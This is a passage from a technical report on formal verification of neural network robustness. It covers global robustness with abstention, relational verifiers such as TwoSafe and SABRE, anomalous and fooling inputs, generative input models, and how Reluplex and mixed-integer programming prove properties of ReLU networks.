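Leino and colleagues let the network abstain. They add a label ⊥, meaning "don't know", and require that

for every x and y in D: if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, then label(x) = label(y), or at least one of the two labels is ⊥.

A walk from a 3 to a 7 then has to cross a band of abstentions between them.

Their networks satisfy this property by construction, so nobody has to run a search afterwards. For each class i, they compute a number Kᵢ such that the score sᵢ never changes by more than Kᵢ times the distance between two inputs, anywhere in the domain. Suppose class j has the top score at x. For each rival i, they calculate

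sᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)r,

which is the rival's score plus the most by which the gap could close within distance r. If this reaches sⱼ(x) for any rival, the network answers ⊥. Otherwise class j stays ahead at every point within r of x.

Setting r = ε/2 gives the global property. If two inputs at most ε apart both receive ordinary labels, their midpoint lies within ε/2 of each. The top class at the midpoint must then match both labels, so the labels are the same.

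Keeping the numbers Kᵢ small is difficult. Leino and colleagues bound them by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. For a conventionally trained network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, this gave a bound of about 12 million, which would make the network abstain almost everywhere. They therefore trained new networks with ⊥ as an extra answer that is never correct, so that training penalises steep scores. The CIFAR-10 network trained this way had a bound of about 16.

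Their published results use Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, instead of the maximum norm.

| Test images | Radius (Euclidean) | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 77.0% | 58.4% |

If every pixel of a 784-pixel digit image changes by t, the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images is 28t. A radius of 1.58 therefore covers changes of up to about 0.056 in every pixel at once.

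The guarantee applies to every input, but the percentages are measured on a test set. They matter because a network that always outputs ⊥ is perfectly robust. Certification is also fast. Leino and colleagues certified the entire CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while two earlier methods took 5.8 seconds and about 42 minutes.

A network can be steep in one place and flat in another, so a single bound for the whole domain may be too loose to certify points that local bounds can. Leino and colleagues proved that a suitable network can, in principle, avoid this problem. If one network can certify a finite set of points with bounds calculated separately around each point, then some network gives those points the same labels and certifies all of them with one global bound. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that network, and they accept that training may fail to produce it.

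### Why comparing two runs costs more

Few developers train networks with such a bound, so a verifier usually has to search over pairs of inputs. Computer scientists call a statement about pairs of runs a *2-safety property*. Katz and colleagues say this property is harder to prove than local robustness because the two copies of the network contain twice as many ReLUs and the inputs are no longer confined to a small box.

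Doubling the number of ReLUs can much more than double the work of verification. Each ReLU has two cases, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations, and two copies of the network have up to 2²ⁿ. For n = 300, the maximum rises from about 10⁹⁰ to about 10¹⁸⁰. Verifiers avoid examining most of these combinations, but the worst case is still much harder for two copies than for one.

A verifier generally has fewer cases to check when the domain is smaller. Inside a small box, most hidden units have inputs that are always positive or always negative, so the verifier can treat those units as linear. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, counted the units whose sign remained uncertain in pairs of network copies with 2,068 ReLUs altogether. The average was 17 when they perturbed an eighth of the input dimensions and 406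 when they perturbed all of them.

The verifier also loses precision if it bounds the two runs separately. In the toy network, the hidden unit h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) takes every value from 0 to 1 over the whole domain. Subtracting one copy's range from the other's therefore shows only that the two values of h₂ differ by at most 1, while for inputs within 0.01 of each other the true difference is at most 0.02. A precise method has to track the difference itself from layer to layer.

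### From 15 ReLUs to 500

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, follow the difference in this way for the confidence condition. Their tool, TwoSafe, carries bounds on the first run, the second run and the difference between them through the network together. For one input that runs from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.1, it starts from

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

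where a, b and c can each take any value from −1 to 1. The shared variable a moves both inputs across the domain together, while b and c move them up to 0.1 apart. These expressions cover exactly the pairs in the domain that lie within 0.1 of each other, a fact that the team proved in the proof assistant Isabelle.

Simpler starting points don't work. The tool would miss every attack if x and y shared all their variables, because x and y would then always be equal. If they shared none, the tool would start by allowing them to differ by as much as 1, instead of 0.1.

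After analysing the last layer, TwoSafe takes each pair of different labels and uses linear programming to look for two close inputs that could receive those labels with enough confidence. If it finds no candidates for any pair of labels, it has proved the property. Otherwise it runs candidates through the actual network. If none is confirmed as a violation, it halves the range of one variable, such as a, b or c, and repeats the analysis on both halves. Splitting the input domain and checking each half separately would be unsound, because it would miss close pairs with one input in each half.

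The 2026 paper also introduces a weaker condition. Its authors call the 2024 version *asymmetric*, because it requires confidence at only one of the two inputs. Suppose a network is 95% confident that a picture shows a dog, and a small change makes it 60% confident that the picture shows a cat. That breaks the asymmetric condition at a threshold of 80%, even though a system that rejects answers below 80% would never act on the label "cat". The *symmetric* condition requires agreement only if both answers are confident:

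for every x and y in D: if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, conf(x) > κ and conf(y) > κ, then label(x) = label(y).

The paper shows that the two conditions differ, using a network that has one input x and gives its two classes the scores x and 0. At κ = 0.75, the network is confident only if x is above about 1.1 or below about −1.1. These zones are about 2.2 apart, so the symmetric condition holds for ε = 1.5. The asymmetric condition fails because the inputs 1.1 and −0.4 are 1.5 apart and get different labels, and the network's confidence at 1.1 is just above 0.75.

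If a system answers ⊥ whenever the confidence is κ or less, the symmetric condition becomes Leino and colleagues' definition. An attacker may still force abstentions under either condition. The symmetric condition may also let an attacker turn an uncertain but correct label into a confident wrong one, which the asymmetric condition rules out.

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on four networks with a limit of two hours per problem. The lowest threshold they tried was 0.6.

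| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Lowest κ proved, asymmetric | Lowest κ proved, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school outcomes | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particle classification | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300, in six layers of 50 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Human activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Human activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

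The 2024 tool succeeded only on the law school network. On the others it ran out of time or memory, or reported counterexamples that were not genuine. According to the 2026 paper, the largest networks in the earlier evaluation had 15 ReLUs, so handling 500 ReLUs is a large advance for confidence-based verification.

However, the same paper's remark that global robustness verifiers handle "at most tens of neurons" is too broad. *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had already put the limit at several thousand neurons.

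The activity-recognition result is the strongest of the four. The network uses 561 sensor measurements to decide whether a person is walking, standing or doing something else, and the proof covers the full range of every measurement, from −1 to 1. TwoSafe proved in about 11 seconds that two inputs cannot get different labels if each measurement differs by at most 0.01, or 1/200 of its range, and the network's confidence is above 0.9 for both inputs. The network's developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier, so other networks of the same size may be much harder to verify. TwoSafe timed out on the particle classifier at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 under both conditions, even though that network has fewer than a fifth as many ReLUs.

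The result for six layers of 50 ReLUs is weaker than the table suggests. The proof covers only part of the domain, because it confines three of the five inputs to narrow ranges. In a quick check, TwoSafe also found no input in that region with confidence above the threshold, so the condition may hold there only because it applies to no inputs. The check did find confident inputs for the other three networks.

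TwoSafe is sound but incomplete. At ε = 0.01, it could not determine whether the activity network satisfies the asymmetric condition at any threshold from 0.6 to 0.9. However, it found a counterexample to the symmetric condition at 0.6, and that pair of inputs also violates the asymmetric condition, so only the thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 are unresolved.

### Splitting on the difference between two runs

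Fukuda and colleagues use the version of global robustness that bounds the change in output, and apply it to one output at a time. They start from RaVeN, an earlier tool that computes approximate bounds on the difference between two runs. When those bounds are too loose to prove the property, their tool, SABRE, divides the problem into cases.

Most verifiers for single networks would split the problem into cases by whether the input to one ReLU is positive or negative. SABRE instead splits it by which of the two runs has the larger input to that ReLU. In a tiny example network, splitting on the sign of one ReLU's input showed that the output difference lies between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting on the difference between the runs at the same position narrowed this to between −0.067 and 0.15.

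The evaluation covered 817 problems. The table compares SABRE with the better of two variants that split on single units. Both columns count only problems that RaVeN had failed to solve.

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting single units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected network | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
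| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems (39%) and left 498 unsolved within time limits of seven minutes to two hours. SABRE is also sound but incomplete, so more time would not always help. Some approximation can remain even after SABRE has split on every difference, because knowing which run has the larger value at a ReLU does not establish whether either value is positive.

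Splitting on single units worked better for CIFAR-10, especially when the two inputs had to be very close. At ε = 1/256 it added 16 problems and SABRE added 5, while at ε = 3/256 it added 4 and SABRE added 8. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the CIFAR-10 network having many units of uncertain sign, so each split on a difference has only a small effect.

Their networks have up to 9,518 neurons, many more than the activity-recognition network, but the proofs for images cover far fewer inputs. For every image benchmark, Fukuda and colleagues set D to a small box around one image from the data set, with a radius between 2/256 and 12/256, and both members of each pair must lie inside that box. They call the property global, but in this report's terms it is a property of a region around a collected image, and the proofs don't cover images outside that region. The aircraft problems cover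 wider regions, taken from the benchmark's descriptions of flight situations.

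## What a network should do on anomalous inputs

A verifier can only look for violations of a condition someone has written down. The condition is easy to write for inputs near a natural image, because that image already has a label. For inputs farther away, people may disagree about what the network should do, or have no view. Goodfellow and Papernot therefore argue that verification has to begin by defining the *legal inputs*, meaning all the inputs the network ought to classify correctly, but nobody has such a definition for images.

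### Four kinds of input

For a network that labels handwritten digits, the right output depends on how the input departs from the data.

| Kind of input | Example | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly altered natural input | A 3 with each pixel moved by at most 0.01 | 3 |
| Corrupted input | A 3 that is blurred, slanted or partly covered | 3, for as long as people can read it |
| Meaningful input from outside the training source | A digit in an unfamiliar style, or a letter | The digit if there is one, otherwise none of the ten labels |
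| Noise | Random pixels | None of the ten labels |

A slightly altered image takes its label from the original. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this label propagation in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. It is convenient because nobody has to look at the altered images, but it covers only a tiny part of the input domain.

Corrupted images usually keep their labels too, but pixel distance is a poor guide to which ones do. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a person, but for most images it is a large change by the usual distance measures. A condition for corrupted inputs therefore has to describe the corruption itself, such as every slant up to some angle. It also needs a limit, and people won't agree on the exact angle at which a 3 becomes unreadable.

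Inputs from outside the training source are harder still. Some have an obvious label, because data sets are often cleaned up in ways that leave out images people can recognise. But a letter has no correct label among the ten digits, even though a capital O can look exactly like a 0. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary labeller that gives every possible image its true class, or ⊥ if no class fits. A classifier should match the labeller wherever the labeller gives a class, so this goal doesn't restrict the classifier's output on noise.

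Goodfellow and Papernot's comparison with compilers applies here. The C standard places no requirements on a program that overflows a signed integer, so a compiler may translate that program into anything and still be correct. This works because the rule is public and programmers can try to follow it. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for images, and a camera passes on whatever is in front of it. Attackers also have good reason to look for inputs on which the designers promised nothing. Leaving a network's behaviour undefined on some inputs is reasonable only if another part of the system keeps those inputs out or makes the network's answer harmless.

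### Confident answers on meaningless images

If a network reported low confidence on meaningless inputs, the rest of the system could ignore its answers to them. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that the networks of the time did not report low confidence on such inputs. The researchers started from random images, changed them at random and kept the changes that raised the network's confidence. Within 50 rounds, a digit classifier with an error rate below 1% was labelling images that looked like static as digits, with 99.99% confidence.

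AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 rounds of changing pixels directly, the median confidence was about 22%, although the images for 45 classes reached 99%. Images made of regular patterns reached a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding a class for fooling images and retraining. After 15 rounds of this on the digit classifier, fooling images made up a quarter of its training set, but the team could still produce new ones that it classified with 99.99% confidence. For the photograph classifier, one retraining cut its median confidence on fooling images from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, which people had made with the same pattern generator, into the new class. It had learned to detect the generator's style rather than whether an image had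 meaning.

### Why scaling an input raises confidence

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a related result that holds however the network was trained. Under a mild condition, for almost any input x, a ReLU classifier's confidence on the scaled input αx approaches 100% as α grows.

1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions. Within a region every hidden unit stays on or stays off, so the score of each class k has the form vₖ·x + aₖ, with a fixed vector vₖ and a fixed number aₖ. Each region is convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.
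2. The points αx form a ray. A ray that leaves a convex region can't come back to it, so it crosses each region at most once. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one and stays there.
3. In that last region, the score of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ. The class with the largest vₖ·x therefore pulls ahead of every other class, by a lead that grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax turns a growing lead into growing confidence. With two classes, a lead of d gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which approaches 1.

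The toy network from the first section shows the effect if we let its inputs exceed 1. At (0.3, 0.4), class A leads by 0.7 and the confidence is 67%. At (3, 4), the lead is 7 and the confidence is 99.9%. At (6, 8), the confidence is 99.9999%, even though the input is far outside the range the network was designed for.

The mild condition is that no region gives two classes the same vector vₖ. The toy network violates it where x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both negative. There, both hidden units and both scores are 0, so the confidence stays at 50% however far away the input is. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine two classes sharing a vector in a normally trained network. The word "almost" excludes directions in which the leading classes tie, such as x₁ = 3x₂ with both inputs positive.

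A system therefore can't reliably catch these inputs by rejecting answers below a confidence threshold, because the confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 100%. Dividing all the scores by a constant before applying softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays this.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, since their pixel values can't grow without limit. To test whether the effect still occurs in images, Hein and colleagues scaled random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. On each of four data sets, the ordinary network was still more than 95% confident on over 98% of the resulting images.

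This weakens the confidence-based form of global robustness, which exempts inputs on which the network has low confidence. A network that labels a patch of noise "3" with high confidence still satisfies the condition at that patch if it also labels all the noise around it "3".

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise, including the most confidently labelled image that an attack could find within 0.3 of each noise image. These are the average confidences of two digit classifiers, whose lowest possible confidence is 10%.

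| Inputs | Ordinary training | Training for low confidence near noise |
|---|---|---|
| Test digits | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 75.2% |
| Pictures of clothing | 65.4% | 23.9% |
| Noise | 46.3% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 16.2% |

The training almost solved the problem for noise but barely changed the result for letters, which look much more like digits than noise does. A condition about noise is easy to state, but a network can meet it and still confidently mislabel meaningful inputs it was never meant to receive.

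### Four conditions to prove

The figures for altered noise come from an attack, so they only show what one search found. A proof needs a condition that holds for every input in some region N of anomalous inputs, and designers can choose from several such conditions.

The strictest condition is *rejection*, which requires the network to abstain (label(x) = ⊥) on every x in N. It needs a network that can abstain, like those of Leino and colleagues, and a description of N. Their global property does not guarantee rejection, because a network can satisfy it while giving all noise the same label.

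A second option is to *bound the confidence*, requiring conf(x) ≤ κ for every x in N. Researchers call this certified detection of unfamiliar inputs. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) uses interval arithmetic to compute the largest lead any class can have over another within a box, then converts these leads into a limit on confidence. For the toy network's box of radius 0.1, the intervals were 0.5 to 0.9 for A and 0 to 0.2 for B. A can therefore lead by at most 0.9 and B can't lead at all, so no input in the box gets a confidence above 71%.

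Each such proof covers a box around one collected unfamiliar image, so it has the same gap as local robustness. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) stresses that a detector must also work on kinds of unfamiliar input missing from its training, because nobody knows which ones will arrive. The certified limits don't extend to such inputs. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concluded that certified methods could not yet match the performance of adversarially trained ones for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

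For a network whose output is a number, designers can instead require a *safe output range*. They then need to know only which outputs are tolerable, not which one is correct. The 2025 verification competition included networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. According to Kaulen and colleagues, some of the properties require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the readings lie within given ranges. Classifiers rarely have a label that is always safe. Even a car that braked at every unrecognisable image might be hit from behind.

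The remaining option is to *exclude* anomalous inputs with a check before the network and prove the property only for inputs that pass. This is like the compiler's arrangement, except that the system enforces the rule instead of relying on the user to follow it. It works well when the check is simple, such as testing whether a speed reading is physically possible. But checking whether an image shows a legible digit probably requires another neural network, which would also have adversarial examples.

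The safeNLP benchmark, also in the 2025 competition, illustrates the difficulty for text. Its proposers suggest using small verified networks as filters in front of larger language systems, for instance to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, 30 of which go into the filter. The verifier must then prove that the filter gives the right answer throughout the smallest box containing all the generated rewordings of one sentence. Other rewordings may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that converts the sentences.

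### Input sets from a generative model

Researchers can train a second network to produce the legal images instead of describing them directly. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. To state the network's safety property in terms of pixels, they would have had to define every image that looks like a runway.

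They trained a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. It takes four numbers and produces a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels. Two of the numbers are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The other two are *latent variables* that account for other differences between images, such as which part of a painted dash is visible. They then joined the generator to the steering network to make a single network with four inputs instead of 128, which a verifier could analyse over its whole input range.

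The team divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the smallest and largest steering commands that could occur in each. They used these bounds to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position across its width if the heading error is reasonably small. If the error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

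These guarantees hold only for images that the generator can produce. To estimate what it misses, Katz, Corso and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the closest image in the generator's range. For the generator they used, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge. Another generator they trained left out large parts of the centre line's dashes. A proof based on it would not have covered those views, and the verifier would not have flagged the gap. They also cut the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced strange artefacts near the limits.

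A good match to the training images still leaves large gaps in what the proof covers. All of those images came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, and the team left other weather, other times of day and pixel noise to future work. Pixel noise matters more than the other two for adversarial examples. Four inputs can produce only a four-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional space of images, so almost any small change to the pixels moves an image off that surface. The proof therefore doesn't cover an attacker who alters individual pixels.

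The experiment was also small. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the original images were in colour and 200 by 360 pixels, and that the team replaced their first generator with a simpler one to make verification feasible.

Benchmarks in the 2025 competition still use this approach. One reuses the taxiing network, and another uses a generator that slants a given handwritten digit by varying amounts. The second is a practical way to state a condition for corrupted inputs, since the verifier has to show that the network labels every slanted version in the set correctly.

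### When the correct label changes inside the box

Requiring every image in a box to keep the original image's label can be wrong even for slightly altered images. At a radius of 0.5, every image's box contains the same uniform grey picture, because any pixel value from 0 to 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey. The network would then have to label that one picture as every digit at once. The requirement can also be wrong at much smaller radii.

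Tramèr and colleagues examined a digit classifier with a proof that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel changes the classifier's correct answer. They wrote a program that turned test digits into other digits within that limit, and one of them also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results. For 88% of the hand-edited digits, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

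| Altered digits, up to 0.4 per pixel | People agreed on a new label | Classifier agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 made by the program | 37% | 63% |
| 50 edited by hand | 88% | 12% |

The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep its answer on the edited digits, where the answer should have changed. At a limit of 0.3, the program's edits changed how people labeled 21% of the digits, so that radius is also too large.

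A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Under a perfect distance, any two images with the same label would be closer together than any two with different labels. A program could then classify every digit correctly by storing one labelled example of each digit and choosing the label of the closest example.

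The opposite mistake is to report a counterexample that people would not call an error. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) call these false positives in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*. In one example, the verifier reports that a 0 becomes a 6, but the picture already looks like both. They took 695 counterexamples that a leading verifier had found for one digit network at a radius of 0.03. Nine other classifiers sorted counterexamples into genuine and false, and the researchers checked the sorted ones by eye. By their counts, 79 of the 695 (about 11%) were false positives, as were 35 of 615 (about 6%) for one CIFAR-10 network.

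They then weakened the condition so that, inside the box, the network could give any label that at least three of the nine classifiers had given the original image. False positives fell to 22 of 682, but the verifier could prove the condition for only 307 images, up from 294. The strict condition had therefore described some failures incorrectly, but it was not the main reason the network failed.

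### Whether small changes are the right threat

Gilmer and colleagues object to the standard condition for a different reason. A box around a natural image represents an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a compelling example of a real system whose attackers face that restriction and found none. Spammers compose their images from scratch. People who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally can crop the picture heavily, because their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

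In experiments, a digit classifier that had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 failed on every image when the attacker could change only the background, but by any amount. Drawing a line across a digit at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six attempts. An attacker can also submit unaltered natural images until the network gets one wrong.

These are good reasons not to treat a local robustness proof as a security guarantee, but they don't show that the condition is useless. If people give every image in a small box the same label, any network that is right on all legal inputs must give that label throughout the box. Local robustness is then a necessary condition for correctness, and a single counterexample proves that the network is wrong, whatever real attackers would do. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, adds in a separate passage of their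 paper that the fast attack produces errors so predictable that attackers can easily exploit them.

Whether a classifier needs to be locally robust depends on the radius. At 0.4, a digit classifier doesn't, because a perfect classifier would violate local robustness on the hand-edited digits. At 1/255, the radius that Kaulen and colleagues list for one of the competition's photograph benchmarks, it is very hard to imagine the correct label changing. Goodfellow and Papernot also deliberately accept a smaller region in which the label is unlikely to change. They call the usual boxes somewhat arbitrary and conservative, and expect the true region with a constant label to be larger and less regular.

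Training a network to meet a necessary condition can still make it worse in other ways. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that classifiers trained for robustness missed changes in the true label more often than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues found the same for digit classifiers trained at radii below 0.1, where the condition is much easier to justify. A verifier that checks only whether labels stay constant would count those classifiers as improvements.

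## How a complete verifier covers infinitely many inputs

A verifier cannot run a network on each of the infinitely many real-valued inputs in a box, but it can still check them all if the network uses ReLUs. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, and a computer can check all the inputs in one piece with a single calculation.

### Finitely many linear cases

A ReLU is *off* when its input is negative and *on* when its input is positive. At zero, it can be called either, because its output is 0 both ways. Fixing every hidden unit as on or off makes each score a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant, as in Hein and colleagues' proof about scaled inputs. Each choice also imposes a linear inequality, since the input to a unit must be at least 0 if the unit is on and at most 0 if it is off.

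The input condition and the negated output condition are usually linear inequalities too, so finding a counterexample with a given combination of on and off units is a *linear programming* problem. Linear programming means finding values that satisfy a list of linear constraints, sometimes while also making a linear expression as large as possible. Standard algorithms solve such problems exactly.

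Complete verifiers can rule out infinitely many inputs at once because of Farkas's lemma. If a list of linear constraints has no solution, then some of them, multiplied by suitable numbers and added together, give a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 0.1. This contradiction excludes every input in the case being checked.

Every input belongs to at least one of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of active and inactive states for n ReLUs, so a verifier that solved a linear program for each combination would be sound and complete, but too slow for all but tiny networks. Practical verifiers use fast approximations to rule out many combinations at once, and split a ReLU into its two cases only where the approximation is too loose.

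### A worked example

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = a − b.

The property to prove is that y ≤ 0.6 for every x. It holds because y is 0 for x ≤ 0, then rises with x to 0.5 and stays there.

Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 1 for a and 0 to 0.5 for b, and so an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1 on y. This bound is too high to prove the property because it combines a = 1, which occurs only at x = 1, with b = 0, which occurs only when x is at most 0.5.

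The *triangle relaxation* does better. A relaxation is a simpler set of constraints that allows everything the network can do and possibly more. For a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the triangle relaxation requires the output h to satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third constraint is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The three lines enclose a triangle, and the bent graph of the ReLU forms two of its sides.

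For the first unit, l = −1 and u = 1, so a ≤ (x + 1)/2. For the second, the constraints that matter here are b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5. The largest y these constraints allow is 0.75, which also exceeds 0.6. It occurs at x = 0.5, with a = 0.75 and b = 0. But the real network has a = 0.5 at that input, so y is 0.5 and the point is a *spurious counterexample*, one that exists only in the relaxation.

The verifier now splits the first ReLU.

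- If it is off, then x ≤ 0 and a = 0. Since b ≥ 0, y is at most 0.
- If it is on, then x ≥ 0 and a = x. Since b ≥ x − 0.5, y is at most 0.5.

| Method | Highest y it allows | Proves y ≤ 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | No |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.75 | No |
| Triangle relaxation, first ReLU off | 0 | Yes |
| Triangle relaxation, first ReLU on | 0.5 | Yes |

Every x falls into one of the two cases, so the property holds for every x. The second ReLU needed no split, leaving two cases to check instead of four. Interval arithmetic would have failed even after the split, because it still allows a = 1 together with b = 0 when the first ReLU is on.

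Now suppose the property is y ≤ 0.4, which is false. The relaxation's highest point is again at x = 0.5. The verifier runs the network there, gets y = 0.5 and returns x = 0.5 as a genuine counterexample, without splitting anything.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Katz and colleagues built their verifier, Reluplex, on the *simplex method*, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex starts with trial values that satisfy all the equations but may lie outside their permitted ranges. It corrects one value at a time until all are in range, or until it finds one that it cannot correct, which shows that the constraints contradict each other.

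Simplex cannot express a ReLU, so Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU constraint.

1. Repair any value that is out of range, as simplex does.
2. When all values are in range, find a ReLU whose output does not match its input, and change one of the two to fit the other. If that pushes another value out of range, go back to step 1.
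3. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split it and search the on and off cases separately.
4. Stop with a counterexample if every range and every ReLU is satisfied, or with a proof if every case has ended in a contradiction.

Suppose Reluplex searches the example network for an input with y ≥ 0.5, which would refute y ≤ 0.4. It starts with x, a, b and y all at 0. The output is too small, so Reluplex can raise a to 0.5, which brings y to 0.5. The first ReLU then has an input of 0 but an output of 0.5, and raising x to 0.5 fixes this mismatch. The input to the second ReLU becomes 0, which matches b = 0, so all the constraints hold and x = 0.5 is a counterexample. Like the demonstration by Katz and colleagues on a network of the same size, this search finishes without a split.

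Repairs alone can repeat without making progress. In a search for y ≥ 0.6, raising a and x to 0.6 gives the second ReLU an input of 0.1, so b has to rise to 0.1, and y drops back to 0.5. Raising a and x again forces b to rise again.

Reluplex also tightens the permitted ranges as it goes. In the example, a = y + b, with y at least 0.6 and b at least 0, so a must be at least 0.6. Because a is positive, the first unit is on, so x is also at least 0.6. The input to the second unit is then at least 0.1, so that unit is on too. With both units on, y is exactly 0.5, which contradicts y ≥ 0.6 and proves the property y ≤ 0.6 without any splits.

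On aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs, Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the ReLUs, this kind of tightening fixed all the others. For the properties Reluplex settled, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69 splits, depending on the property. Reluplex also traces each contradiction back to the splits that caused it. If Reluplex is eight splits deep and the contradiction follows from the first five, it can undo the last three together.

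Reluplex always terminates, given exact arithmetic. With a suitable rule for choosing which value to change, the simplex repairs end after finitely many steps. Reluplex repairs each ReLU a fixed number of times before splitting on it, and a split settles that ReLU for the rest of the branch. Once every ReLU is settled, plain simplex decides the linear problem that remains. Katz and colleagues used this argument to prove the method complete for ReLU networks with linear conditions on inputs and outputs. Their program used rounded arithmetic for speed, so the proof does not cover it.

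### Mixed-integer programming

A second approach hands the whole problem to an existing optimisation solver. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, represent the state of each ReLU by a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For a unit with input z between l and u and output h, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l(1 − d), d = 0 or 1.

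If d = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z. Combined with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, and since h ≥ 0, z is non-negative and the unit is on. If d = 0, the third inequality forces h = 0, and since h ≥ z, z ≤ 0 and the unit is off. A unit that cannot change sign within the box is called *stable* and needs no d.

The solver starts by letting d take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. This loosened version is the triangle relaxation. For the first unit of the example, the constraints are a ≤ d and a ≤ x + 1 − d, and adding them gives 2a ≤ x + 1. At the relaxation's highest point, where x = 0.5 and a = 0.75, d must be 0.75, so the unit is neither off (d = 0) nor on (d = 1). The solver therefore tries d = 0 and d = 1 separately, which are the two cases worked out above.

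The usefulness of the encoding depends on how tight the bounds l and u are. If the only known bounds on the input to the first unit were −100 and 100, adding the two constraints would give a ≤ (x + 100)/2, which allows a to be 50.25 at x = 0.5. Any l and u that enclose the true range give a correct encoding, but loose bounds produce a relaxation that proves nothing, so the verifier has to rely entirely on splitting.

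Tjeng and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into the bounds. They first compute them by interval arithmetic, then solve a slower linear program only for units whose sign is still uncertain. They compute the bounds only over the box around the chosen image. When they computed them over all possible images instead, for one digit classifier, the average number of cases the solver examined per image rose from about 2 to about 650. They save further work by dropping any class whose score cannot be the highest anywhere in the box.

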